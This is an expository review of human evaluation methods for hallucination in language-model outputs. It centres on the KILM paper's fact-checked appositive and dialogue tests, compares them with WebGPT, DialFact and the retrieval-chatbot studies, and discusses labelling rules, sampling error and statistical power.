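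Under the RHO rules, raters judge whether a reply is faithful to the supplied facts, not whether it is true. In one conversation, the human correctly replies that Judy Davis also starred in *My Brilliant Career*. The supplied facts mention only *The Ref*, so the reply counts as a hallucination, though a KILM rater could have confirmed the claim with a quick search.

For fluency, Ji and colleagues kept the A/B test with the same four answer options as KILM, but they report "both" and "neither" together as ties. Against one other model, theirs won 17% of comparisons, lost 12.67% and tied 70.33%. In most of those ties, both replies were presumably fluent, but the combined figure doesn't separate these from ties where neither was.

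A third approach is to make the system supply its own evidence. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write an answer based on them. To compare two answers, a rater takes each in turn, reads it with its quotations, rates how trustworthy the sources are, and marks how well the quotations support each claim. A claim counts as supported if a reliable quotation backs it or if it is common knowledge. Raters do not have to do their own research. After reviewing both answers, the rater compares them on several points and overall, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

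Nakano and colleagues argue that this makes the judgements more accurate and more consistent, because it is much easier to write clear rules for whether a passage supports a claim than for whether the claim is true. They say the main weakness is that the method rewards a model for picking quotations that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Raters who read only the quotations won't see pages that contradict them.

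A tie counts as half a win for each side in the overall scores. Raters preferred the best model's answers to human-written ones 56% of the time, but this figure does not measure how often either contained unsupported claims.

This design would not have worked for KILM, because BART wrote from what it had learned in training and had no sources to quote. Nakano and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared their model's answers with popular answers from Reddit, which usually cite no sources. They removed the model's quotations, hired new raters and told them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. This is close to the KILM procedure, except that a false claim a rater already believes will seem obvious and go unchecked. Nakano and colleagues considered this the less meaningful of their two comparisons, partly because checking an answer without references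 often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

### Which parts of a chat are claims

An appositive nearly always makes a checkable claim. A line of conversation may not, and raters need a rule for telling the difference.

*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines a reply as verifiable if it contains at least one piece of factual information that Wikipedia could confirm or refute. Personal opinions and personal information do not count. If someone asks whether you have been to Ireland, "I haven't been but want to!" is non-verifiable, but adding that Ireland is in the North Pacific makes the reply verifiable and false. Raters agreed only moderately on how to apply this rule. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.49. One difficult case was "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time", which is phrased as a fact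 but is probably an opinion.

Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, work sentence by sentence instead, with up to three yes/no questions:

1. Does the sentence only agree, disagree or give feedback? If so, it needs no check.
2. Does it provide new information? If not, it needs no check. Suggestions and advice belong here.
3. Does everything in it come from the speaker's own opinions, experiences or feelings? If so, it needs no check. If not, it does.

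The word "everything" in the last question is useful because people often mix personal statements with factual claims. One sentence in the data begins "I don't know" and goes on to say that bamboo is the fastest-growing plant in the world. The second half needs to be checked even though the first half is personal.

The rules exempt personal statements from fact-checking, even when a chatbot makes them. "I love to surf" therefore needs no check when a program writes it, although a program cannot surf. Kamei and colleagues accept this because they think opinions and feelings make a conversation more attractive. Researchers who care about honesty may want to treat a program's invented experiences as false.

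Longer answers usually contain several claims, and raters do better with one at a time. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots answer questions about the news, keeps a claim only if it makes sense by itself, is specific enough to check, contains a single assertion and keeps the meaning of the original answer. "She was finance minister and later an Olympic swimmer" would become two claims, one true and one false. KILM instead gives the whole output one label, which is reasonable for a three-word phrase but rather crude for a long reply.

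### Claims that a search cannot settle

Sometimes a rater searches and finds no evidence for or against a claim. A yes/no label cannot record this, and Xu and colleagues do not say how their raters handled such cases. NewsBench and RHO use opposite rules. NewsBench counts a claim as false only if there is clear evidence against it and counts all other claims, including ambiguous ones, as true, whereas RHO counts a reply as hallucinated if the supplied facts cannot confirm it.

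The choice can decide which model wins. Suppose that raters check 100 outputs from each of two models:

| | Confirmed | Refuted | Unsettled | Pass rate if unsettled is true | Pass rate if unsettled is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 80% | 50% |
| Model B | 60 | 35 | 5 | 65% | 60% |

Model A wins by 15 points under the lenient rule and loses by 10 under the strict one. This could be because it writes about obscure people, or because it invents details so minor that no web page contradicts them. The lenient rule rewards such inventions, while the strict rule penalises correct facts that are hard to find.

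The safer solution is to add a third label, as Gupta and colleagues do by using "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Knowledge from Large Pre-Trained Models for Unsupervised Knowledge-Grounded Conversation*, divide the third label according to whether the unconfirmed claim fits common sense, conflicts with it, or can't be judged by it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reserves "not enough information" for real claims that lack evidence, and adds "unevaluable" for statements such as opinions and "unclear" for text that makes no sense.

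When raters can also choose "not enough information", a majority vote may no longer be the best way to combine their labels. If two raters find nothing and the third finds a page that refutes the claim, the majority label is "not enough information". *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* lets "supported" or "refuted" override that label, because they come with evidence. That seems right to the extent that the evidence is good, since failing to find a page is only weak evidence that none exists.

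Raters also need a rule for cautious answers. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, labels them as free of hallucination. It gives the same label to a mostly correct answer with a partly inaccurate detail, and has the rater write down the inaccurate part separately. That answer would fail under a rule that requires the whole output to be true.

### Facts that change, and the context a rater sees

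As the example of Thierry Henry's job at Monaco showed, a true claim can become false. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) classes a question as time-sensitive only if it has a verifiable factual answer and that answer can change. A question about who manages Monaco meets both conditions, whereas one about Henry's birth year does not, because the answer cannot change. A rater checking the manager's name therefore needs to know which date to use.

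For the comparison with Reddit, Nakano and colleagues told raters to accept anything that had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were therefore all correct answers to the question of who is president of the United States. This rule is fair to a model whose training data is a few years old, but it excuses the kind of mistake that matters in an appositive. For example, raters would accept a March 2017 news story that called Jaresko "Minister of Finance in Ukraine" without "former".

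Wilde and colleagues tell raters the date when the program wrote its answer and ask whether the claim was true then. That suits a chatbot answering questions about current events. For appositives, the right date is when the news story was published, which may be years before the program wrote the appositive. A rater who just searches the web will mostly find what is true on the day of the search.

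Raters also need enough of the surrounding text to know what a claim is about. In one of the DialFact examples, a reply reads "It is an island in the north Atlantic right?", and only the previous line shows that "it" means Ireland. Names can be ambiguous too. Xu and colleagues mention "Titanic", which can be a ship or a 1997 film, so calling it a "British passenger liner" is correct only when the text is about the ship. This is one reason their raters saw the context.

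Splitting an answer into separate claims makes the problem worse, because pronouns lose the words they refer to. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes VeriScore, a program that uses neighbouring sentences as context when extracting claims and keeps only the verifiable ones. NewsBench goes further by requiring each claim to make sense alone while still giving raters the original question and the full answer.

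### Replies that state no facts

In the conversation task, Xu and colleagues counted the hallucination label only for informative replies. Without this rule, a model could score 100% by answering "That's interesting!" every time. But with it, the two models' rates no longer cover the same conversations.

Suppose that each model replies to 100 people. 40 of model A's replies contain factual claims, and 24 of those are correct, so its not-hallucinated rate is 60%. For model B, 80 replies contain factual claims and 44 are correct, a rate of 55%. Model A has the better rate, but model B produced almost twice as many correct factual replies, along with 36 false ones compared with model A's 16. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a false reply does.

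The rule also weakens the pairing. If only one of the two replies contains a fact, there is nothing to compare it with. And if model A's replies contain facts only about famous topics while model B's also cover obscure ones, the test is harder for model B, which the shared context was meant to prevent. The effect was probably small in this experiment, because the two versions of BART were about equally informative.

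One remedy is to add a figure that covers every reply. Nakano and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. With one style of prompt, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of them, which counts as truthful but not informative. They therefore gave two figures for each model. The best version of WebGPT was truthful on 75% of all questions, and both truthful and informative on 54%.

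### Recent guidance

Tests like KILM's are rare. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination published from 2019 to 2024. Most compared the output with the input text, which is the natural choice for a summary. Only seven checked it against outside knowledge, and only five used pairwise comparison. Many were also poorly documented. Eighteen gave no guidelines for raters, and only six included examples.

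Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that researchers' definition of hallucination state what raters should compare the output with, whether a claim counts as hallucinated only when it is contradicted or also when nobody can verify it, and how many types of error there are. KILM's description covers the first point, since raters used the web, and the last, since they gave a yes/no label, but it doesn't explain how they treated claims that nobody could verify. Schmidtová and colleagues also recommend trying the definition on raters before the main test, reporting how well raters agreed even if agreement is low, and filling in a standard datasheet about the evaluation. Only one of the papers they surveyed used such a datasheet.

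Two recent projects show why a trial round helps. In *FECT* (2025), people first checked AI-written claims about customer-service calls without instructions, and they understood "factual" in different ways. *FECT* then introduced a guideline under which raters break each claim into parts before judging it. After Wilde and colleagues revised their rules for classifying the sources that chatbots cite, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.74 to 0.82.

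Raters can also keep a record of what they found. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, raters saved the URL and the passage they relied on, and marked the words that were wrong in each refuted claim. If two raters disagree about Jaresko, someone can then open both pages and see whether one is out of date or about a different person.

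## One pair of models scored by metrics and by fact-checking raters

Xu and colleagues evaluated BART before and after KILM training, using both word-overlap metrics and raters who checked the outputs for false claims. For descriptions of people, the word-overlap scores fell after training, while the share of outputs without false claims rose.

### The extra training

BART was first trained to restore hidden pieces of text. Xu and colleagues took the smaller version, BART-base, and continued this training for 7,000 steps on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. In each passage they picked a linked name at random, put markers around it and added its short description, such as "Fictional character throughout the DC Universe" for the Joker. They then hid the whole description and trained BART to reconstruct it from the surrounding text. The descriptions average about 14 words and cover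 more than 2.3 million people, places and other subjects.

The two versions of the model had the same design and nearly the same size. For the conversations, the researchers trained both versions further on Wizard of Wikipedia, without the Wikipedia passages. For the appositives, they did no further training and had each version fill a gap after the name.

### The results

The table gives each score before and after the extra training. Higher is better for every score except perplexity, where lower is better. The F1 and METEOR scores are for the "constrained" setting, which contains only examples with a matching fact in Wikidata.

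| Test set | F1 | METEOR | ROUGE-1 | Perplexity | Not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, news | 12.1 → 9.7 | 5.6 → 3.7 | – | – | 28.3% → 42.0% |
| People, Wikipedia | 9.2 → 8.8 | 4.3 → 3.7 | – | – | 32.7% → 50.3% |
| Organisations, news | 8.4 → 17.6 | 2.4 → 8.1 | – | – | 41.7% → 56.8% |
| Organisations, Wikipedia | 5.2 → 9.7 | 1.9 → 4.4 | – | – | 49.7% → 61.0% |
| Dialogue, seen topics | – | – | 18.7 → 19.3 | 17.1 → 21.5 | 48.4% → 60.3% |
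| Dialogue, unseen topics | – | – | 17.5 → 17.9 | 20.9 → 26.9 | 46.6% → 58.8% |

For people in the news, F1 fell by a fifth and METEOR by a third. Someone choosing between the two versions by these scores would have kept the original, even though raters found false claims in more of its output. The drop in F1 for people on Wikipedia is small enough to be chance. But both metrics also fell for people in every other comparison Xu and colleagues ran, including those that used the larger BART and those that did not require a matching Wikidata fact.

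The likely reason is the kind of description the model learned. Wikipedia's short descriptions of people mostly give nationality and occupation. For example, the actors Columbus Short and Drew Fuller are both described as "American actor". The appositives people write range from biography to relationships with other people, so a model that writes "American actor" will often be right but seldom share a word with the reference. Some references are also odd. In one printed example, the appositive should follow "Magic Johnson" in a sentence about his matchup with Larry Bird, and the reference is "a rivalry that lasted throughout their professional careers". That phrase describes the matchup, so "American basketball player" would score zero even though it is true of Johnson.

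F1 also did not reflect simpler improvements. For people in the news, raters accepted 48.0% of the original model's outputs as appositives, and 94.0% of its outputs after the training. The share they found suitable for the context rose from 14.3% to 36.0%.

For organisations, F1 and METEOR rose along with the raters' scores. A Wikipedia description such as "American comic book publisher" is probably closer to what a journalist would write about a company. Xu and colleagues conclude from the comparison that automatic metrics "do not capture important dimensions such as hallucinations". The results for organisations fit that conclusion, since a metric can rise with accuracy without measuring it. F1 alone does not show whether a given test is more like the one for organisations or the one for people.

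Raters still found something false in the trained model's output in 58% of their judgements on people in the news. Its errors could also be elaborate. For the Burma Socialist Programme Party, the original model wrote only "PSP". The trained one wrote that Ne Win had founded the party in 1948 and that it was one of the country's two major parties in the 1980s and 1990s. Ne Win actually founded it in 1962, and it was the only legal party for most of its existence. The reference is "BSPP", so both outputs get an F1 of zero.

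### Perplexity and the conversations

In the conversations, ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.6 and 0.4 points on the two test sets, while the raters' not-hallucinated rate rose by about 12 points on both. Xu and colleagues report that both ROUGE-1 gains are statistically significant at p < 0.05, meaning that two equally good models would show a difference this large by chance less than 5% of the time. With thousands of replies, even a very small difference can be significant. Raters scored only 100 conversations per test set, and the rise in the not-hallucinated rate is significant at p < 0.05 for seen topics but misses that threshold for unseen ones (p < 0.07).

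Perplexity became worse on both test sets. It measures how well a model predicts the human reply, one token at a time:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the human replies, and $p(t_i)$ is the probability the model gave to token $t_i$ after seeing the conversation and the tokens before it. A model that always split its probability evenly among 20 tokens, including the one the human wrote, would have a perplexity of 20. The rise from 17.1 to 21.5 means the geometric mean probability of the next human-written token fell from 5.8% to 4.7%. The calculation doesn't depend on what the model itself would have written or on whether the human reply is true.

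Xu and colleagues attribute the worse perplexity to hallucinations in the human replies, since a model that hallucinates less will give those replies a lower probability. That could be right, but they didn't test it by computing perplexity separately for replies with and without hallucinations and checking whether it rose only for the first group. A more mundane explanation is that 7,000 steps of training on encyclopedia text made the model worse at predicting chat. A control model called "Merge" makes this plausible. It had the same number of extra steps on Wikipedia text, but with the descriptions added as ordinary sentences ("Joker (character) is fictional character throughout the DC Universe") instead of in the special format. Its perplexity was almost identical, at 21.4 and 26.8.

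### Did the model learn more facts?

The raters' scores rose on all six test sets, but more knowledge is only one possible reason.

For appositives, part of the gain may come from the trained model producing appositives more often. Depending on the group, raters accepted only 26.0% to 48.5% of the original model's outputs as appositives, against 89.9% to 98.0% after the training. It isn't clear how raters applied the hallucination question to text that doesn't describe the name, but they didn't fail all of it. For organisations in the news, raters passed the original model's output as free of hallucination in 41.7% of judgements but accepted it as an appositive in only 26.0%, so in at least 15.7% of judgements they passed text that they did not accept as an appositive.

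The share of appositives that contain no false claims would be more informative, but the published percentages aren't enough to calculate it. For people in the news, if every output from the original model that passed the fact check was an appositive, then 28.3/48.0, or 59%, of its appositives were free of false claims. The trained model could have reached at most 42.0/94.0, or 45%, so in that case the original was the more accurate of the two when it produced an appositive. But if none of the original's passing outputs were appositives, its accuracy on appositives was zero. Calculating the actual share would require the raters' answers to both questions for each output.

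The two versions also received different prompts. The trained model's prompt contained the markers from its training, including one that introduces a description, which the original had not been trained on. Xu and colleagues note in the code repository that they used different methods for the two versions. This is reasonable if the aim is to get the best output from each model, but the comparison then includes the effect of a clearer instruction.

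A vaguer model will also make fewer errors, because "American actor" is harder to get wrong than a description of someone's role in a particular event. Xu and colleagues write that in the conversations the trained model sometimes hallucinates less "by including a bit less information". When the other speaker says they love *The Simpsons*, the original model replies that Homer Simpson and Matt Groening created the show, while the trained one correctly names only Groening. When asked about skiing, the original adds that it is the most popular sport in the world, while the trained model says only that it doesn't ski much. The share of replies containing checkable facts hardly changed (64.0% to 63.0% on seen topics, 70.3% to 69.3% on unseen ones), so the trained model was not simply avoiding facts. But that figure doesn't measure how many claims each reply makes, and a reply with fewer claims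 has fewer chances to be wrong.

Question answering gives some independent support for the idea that the model had learned more facts. The answers are short, so exact match is a fairly good test of truth. With one worked example in the prompt, training raised BART-base's score from 2.2 to 7.0 on Natural Questions, from 3.9 to 10.4 on Web Questions and from 9.6 to 12.6 on TriviaQA. But without an example, the trained models mostly did worse than the originals. On fill-in-the-blank statements about people's dates and places of birth, accuracy fell from 5.7% to 4.0%. The training seems to have taught the model what people are known for, but made it less accurate on other facts about them.

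Xu and colleagues go further and call the trained model "less knowledgeable" about people than the original, citing their human evaluation. But by the raters' scores, the trained model did better on people than the original. Both models did worse on people than on organisations.

It is also unclear how much the special format contributed. In the conversations, the Merge control scored 19.3 and 18.0 on ROUGE-1, within 0.1 of KILM's scores, but Xu and colleagues report no human ratings or appositive scores for it. If raters had found as few hallucinations in Merge's replies as in KILM's, ordinary training on Wikipedia would be enough to explain the gain in dialogue. If they had found many more, ROUGE would have missed a large difference in error rates. Xu and colleagues also report human ratings only for BART-base, so it is unknown whether the larger BART improved by as much.

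### Sampling error

With three judgements on each of its 50 items, every appositive group had only 150 judgements. (The paper mentions 600 annotations "in total for both tasks", which is presumably the number for each task.)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for how far such percentages typically stray by chance. For a share $p$ of $n$ independent judgements, and for the difference between two such shares:

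$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

For people in the news ($n$ = 150), the standard errors are 3.7 points for the original model, 4.0 for the trained one, and 5.5 for the difference between them. The observed difference of 13.7 points is 2.5 standard errors, which is above the conventional significance threshold of 1.96.

The 150 judgements aren't independent, because three raters judged each output. If the three always agreed, the second and third would add no information, and $n$ would effectively be 50. The standard error of the difference would then be about 9.5 points, and the observed difference only 1.45 times as large. Miller describes a correction for grouped data as a "sliding scale" between these extremes. With three judgements per item and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, the standard error is $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$ times what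 it would be for 150 independent judgements. The difference for people in the news stays above 1.96 standard errors only if $\rho$ is below about 0.32. Neither the preprint nor the published version of the KILM paper reports how well raters agreed, so $\rho$ is unknown. Careful raters with a clear definition should agree more than that, which would make the judgements better but leave fewer independent observations.

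These formulas also slightly overstate precision on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 independent data points, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

Pairing helps in the other direction. The calculation so far ignores the fact that both models described the same 50 names, some of them easy for both and some hard. Comparing the models name by name removes this shared variation:

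$$SE_{paired} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. If $r$ were 0.5, the standard error with $n$ = 50 would fall from 9.5 to 6.7 points, and the difference would be just over two standard errors. The correlation may well have been lower, because the original model often failed to write an appositive at all, and these failures may have had little to do with how famous the name was.

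The usual paired test for yes/no labels is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes. It ignores every item on which both outputs pass or both fail. If only A passes on $a$ items and only B on $b$, the test statistic is $(a-b)^2/(a+b)$, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. In an invented example with 100 items, only A passes on 14 and only B on 2, which gives 144/16 = 9. In a second invented example, also with 100 items, the counts are 30 and 18, which gives 144/48 = 3. Model A leads by 12 points in both, but only the first result is significant, because in the second the models disagree so often that a lead of 12 could easily be luck. The two models' not-hallucinated rates are therefore not enough to run the test.

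Xu and colleagues used a paired t-test for their human results, but they don't say whether they applied it to the 150 judgements or to the 50 items. If they applied it to the judgements, the p-values would be too small. They list no human ratings among the contents of their code repository, so outsiders can't redo the analysis.

The evidence for KILM is stronger when the groups are combined. Averaged over the two groups of people, the not-hallucinated rate rose by 15.7 points. That is 2.3 standard errors, even counting only the 100 items and assuming that pairing doesn't reduce the error. Over all four appositive groups, the average rise is 14.4 points, or 3.0 standard errors. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, including the disagreement with F1 on people, but it is harder to rule out for people in the news alone.

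The comparison is also uncertain because the raters judged small random samples, while the F1 and METEOR scores cover the test sets. Xu and colleagues do not report the metrics for the rated items alone, or say whether all of those items came from the constrained setting.

### How large a human test should be

Statistical power is the probability that a test will find a significant difference when there is a real one of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If a training method truly raised the not-hallucinated rate from 30% to 40%, a test with 50 items would detect the improvement only about 18% of the time, assuming an unpaired analysis and raters who always agree. Reaching 80% power would take about 350 items, or about 180 with a paired analysis and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations and can also correct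 for the number of comparisons, which matters for a study like KILM, with three questions on each of six test sets.

Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons of models based on human ratings from papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, raters saw 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. In simulations with typical variation between raters and items, a test with three raters and 100 items had too little power to detect a true difference below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The KILM differences in hallucination range from 0.11 to 0.18, and each appositive group had only 50 items. The simulations are only a rough guide here because they used graded ratings, not yes/no labels.

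When power is low, significant results also tend to exaggerate the true difference. In the example with 50 items, only a difference of about 19 points or more is significant, so if the true difference is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction is nearly double that or more. Card and colleagues give an example with 500 items, a true difference of 2 points, and two models that agree on 90% of items. The power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is close to 80% and the factor drops to 1.1. The true effect of KILM could therefore be smaller than the published one, especially in any single group.

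A power calculation for the KILM test has to assume a true difference based on something other than the test's own result, such as earlier studies or the smallest improvement that would matter to a user. Card and colleagues warn against using the observed 13.7 points, because the calculated power would then be only the p-value in another form.

With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between more items and more judgements per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that the better choice depends on the measure. For a measure based on counting wins, more items with fewer ratings each gave lower p-values, while two measures based on the size of errors benefited more from extra ratings per item. The not-hallucinated rate is an average of yes/no labels, for which more items are better. If Xu and colleagues had spread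 their 150 judgements over 150 names, they would have had more independent information, but no protection against a careless search and no way to measure agreement between raters.

Judgements are also correlated because one person rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values rise when the analysis takes each rater's habits across items into account, and that a reliable test then needs more raters. On one dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100. Xu and colleagues do not say how many raters they had. If three people split the work equally, one person's habit of accepting claims they couldn't verify would affect a third of the judgements, though it would apply to both models.

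## Human tests that left out the fact-check or the pairing

The raters in the KILM test compared two outputs side by side and looked up the facts. Other studies of the same tasks did only one of these. For both appositive datasets, raters chose between a journalist's phrase and a program's but were not asked to check the facts in either. Shuster and colleagues had raters look for false statements in chatbot replies, but showed them one reply at a time.

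### A journalist's phrase or a program's

Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested copynet, an LSTM that can copy words from its input. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them two versions of a sentence, one with the writer's appositive and one with copynet's. The workers said which version they would "prefer to read in a news article", or that the two were equally good or bad. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the result.

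For people, the writer's phrase won 46.3% of the votes and the program's won 47.3%. For organisations, the writer's won 66.0% and the program's 26.5%. Copynet's automatic scores on news were very low, with a METEOR of 2.24 out of 100 for people and 1.37 for organisations. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues concluded that the metrics "may have severely under-represented the abilities of the models".

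That may well be right, since a true description can score zero if it shares no words with the reference. But the workers never had to say whether a phrase was true. They spent an average of 53 seconds on each pair, which left little time to look anything up, so they could easily have chosen a phrase that was plausible but false.

Kementchedjhieva and colleagues give two versions of a sentence about a case that Damcho Dorji filed against the government of Bhutan in November 2010. One calls him "the Foreign Minister of Bhutan" and the other "one of the only two members of the Opposition". The second is correct, because Dorji did not become foreign minister until 2015. A careful reader might wonder why a foreign minister would take his own government to court, but a hurried one could prefer the ministerial title, which is shorter and sounds like something a newspaper would print.

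The near-tie for people may therefore mean that Copynet wrote many true descriptions that the metrics scored too low, or many false ones that the workers didn't notice. Both probably happened, but the votes don't show in what proportion. The workers could have missed many false descriptions. In the KILM test, nearly all of the trained model's outputs for people in the news passed as appositives, but raters who searched the web found something false in more than half.

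The workers did reject phrases that were obviously wrong. For organisations, copynet sometimes just repeated the name, and in one printed output it described a radio station as "the Democratic Republic of the Congo". Workers could reject such phrases without looking anything up, which may partly explain why the program did so much worse on organisations.

### The preference for saying something

The program could also leave a name without an appositive, and the test included these cases unless the writer had done the same. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues looked through 100 pairs in which the writer's version had won, 50 about people and 50 about organisations. In half of the 100 pairs, only the writer had added an appositive.

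Workers seemed to strongly prefer sentences with a description. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues suggest this may be because the workers saw only one sentence, without its context. The article might already have explained who someone was, making a second explanation unnecessary, but the workers couldn't know that.

This preference makes the votes hard to read as a measure of accuracy. A program that adds nothing can't add anything false, yet it loses. The preference could also have given copynet wins in sentences where the writer saw no need for a description but copynet supplied one, whether or not it was true.

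In the other half of the 100 pairs, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues found phrases that were too general, phrases based on the wrong piece of information, and repeated names. They had no separate category for false phrases. One of their examples is the phrase "the President of Fiji" after the name of Frank Bainimarama, in a sentence about a court ruling against his government. They explain that the workers preferred no phrase because this one was redundant. But it was also false, since Bainimarama was prime minister at the time and the sentence itself mentions the president as someone else.

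A bigger limitation is that all 100 pairs were comparisons the program had lost. The analysis therefore missed any false phrase convincing enough to beat the writer's.

### When the program knows which facts to use

Kang and colleagues had earlier run a similar test on 500 sentences from PoMo, also on Mechanical Turk. Workers saw the journalist's phrase and a program's phrase in context, and either picked the better one or called them equal. The test covered two versions of the program. The "oracle" version received only the Wikidata facts that matched the journalist's phrase, so the choice of what to write about had already been made. The other version received the ten facts that a separate model ranked most relevant.

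| Program's facts | Journalist preferred | Program preferred | Equal | F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 46.0% | 43.2% | 10.8% | 56.2 | 25.3 |
| Top ten by ranking | 57.6% | 20.0% | 22.4% | 40.3 | 18.5 |

Here the oracle version did better in both the votes and the metrics. This would be expected if the two versions differ mainly in whether they chose the same facts as the journalist, because choosing those facts raises word overlap and usually suits the sentence too. The journalists lead the oracle version by only 14 sentences out of 500, which could easily be chance.

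The workers tended to prefer the program's phrases when these were shorter and more general than the journalist's. They preferred journalists' long, detailed phrases when the details were especially relevant to the rest of the sentence. The program's phrases averaged 3.8 tokens and the journalists' 5.8, so workers may have chosen some of the program's phrases because they were shorter.

PoMo supplies facts from Wikidata, so a program has less need to invent them, but it can still present a past office as a current one. In a story about a British party leadership contest, the journalist called Kenneth Clarke "a former chancellor of the exchequer". The oracle version wrote "the Chancellor of the Exchequer" and another version wrote "the Home Secretary". Clarke had held both offices, but years earlier. An American crowdworker with no reason to look him up might find nothing wrong with either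 phrase.

Comparing the two studies gives another reason to doubt that such votes measure accuracy. The PoMo oracle program, which was given the right facts, won 43.2% of its comparisons. Copynet won 47.3% of its comparisons about people, even though its METEOR score was less than a tenth as high and Wikidata lacked the relevant fact for most appositives in its test data. The studies used different sentences and different versions of METEOR, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the preference votes didn't distinguish a program that had the right facts from one that often lacked them, which a fact-check probably would have done.

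Leaving out the fact-check can be the right decision. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues wanted to find out whether appositives are specific to their sentences, and scores for accuracy would have confused that question. They told workers to disregard whether phrases were correct and to score how relevant each one was to a sentence. The phrases were the journalist's own and up to ten others that journalists had used for the same person elsewhere. For a sentence about J. K. Rowling's years on welfare, one of the options was "a teacher by training". The journalists' original phrases got high marks more often than the others.

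### Checking replies one at a time

Shuster and colleagues wanted to know whether retrieval makes a chatbot more truthful. A retrieval model first searches a collection of texts for the passages most relevant to the conversation. In this case the collection was all of Wikipedia, cut into 100-word passages. The model then writes its reply with those passages as additional input, so it doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training.

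For each model, Shuster and colleagues had researchers from their own lab rate 100 replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations on unseen topics. With each reply, the raters saw the conversation, the human wizard's reply and the passage that the wizard had used. If the model had retrieved passages, they also saw the one that shared the most words with its reply. They answered four questions:

1. Does the reply make sense, both by itself and in the conversation?
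2. Is it engaging, so that the rater wants to continue the conversation?
3. Does it contain some correct information?
4. Is some of it factually incorrect?

The last question gives the hallucination rate. Raters could answer "unclear" if they couldn't tell whether a reply was knowledgeable or hallucinated. The table compares their answers with the automatic scores for BART and for two retrieval models built on it, each using five passages.

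| Model | Hallucination | Some correct information | Engaging | F1 | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| RAG-Token | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% | 21.7 | 20.8 |
| FiD-RAG | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% | 20.4 | 27.8 |

BART had the highest rates of both hallucination and engaging replies. Asked for a favourite Elvis Presley song, it named "Love Me Do" and gave the release year as 1999. The answer was friendly and natural, but the song is by the Beatles and came out in 1962. The differences in engagement are small enough to be partly chance, so they don't show that people enjoy false replies more. But asking raters only whether they liked the replies would not have revealed that two thirds of BART's contained something false.

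### Where F1 gave the wrong order

F1 correctly ranks both retrieval models above BART, but it ranks RAG-Token above FiD-RAG, which hallucinated less than half as often. Knowledge F1, which compares a reply with the wizard's source passage, ranks all three correctly. So does ROUGE-L, though its scores for the two retrieval models differ by only 0.6 points (21.7 and 22.3).

The raters separated BART from RAG-Token more clearly than they separated RAG-Token from FiD-RAG. If each model had 100 independent judgements, the first gap is more than eight standard errors and the second is only about two, which is at the usual threshold for significance. Shuster and colleagues do not report how many people judged each reply or how well they agreed.

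They also tested retrieving 25 passages instead of 5. For RAG-Token, hallucination rose from 17.0% to 21.5%, and they point out that F1 rose too. Both changes are too small to prove much. The rise in hallucination is less than one standard error, and on their validation data F1 went from 22.5 to 22.6 for seen topics and stayed at 21.7 for unseen ones.

FiD-RAG is a better example. Its hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8% with the additional passages, an increase of about 2.5 standard errors. On unseen topics in the validation data, F1 rose from 22.0 to 22.7, while Knowledge F1 fell from 25.5 to 22.3. A developer using F1 to choose the number of passages would have picked the setting with more than twice the hallucination rate.

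Shuster and colleagues also correlated the metrics with hallucination across the nine models the raters judged. A metric that follows accuracy should have a correlation close to −1. The correlation was −0.95 for Knowledge F1, −0.84 for Rare F1 and −0.55 for ordinary F1.

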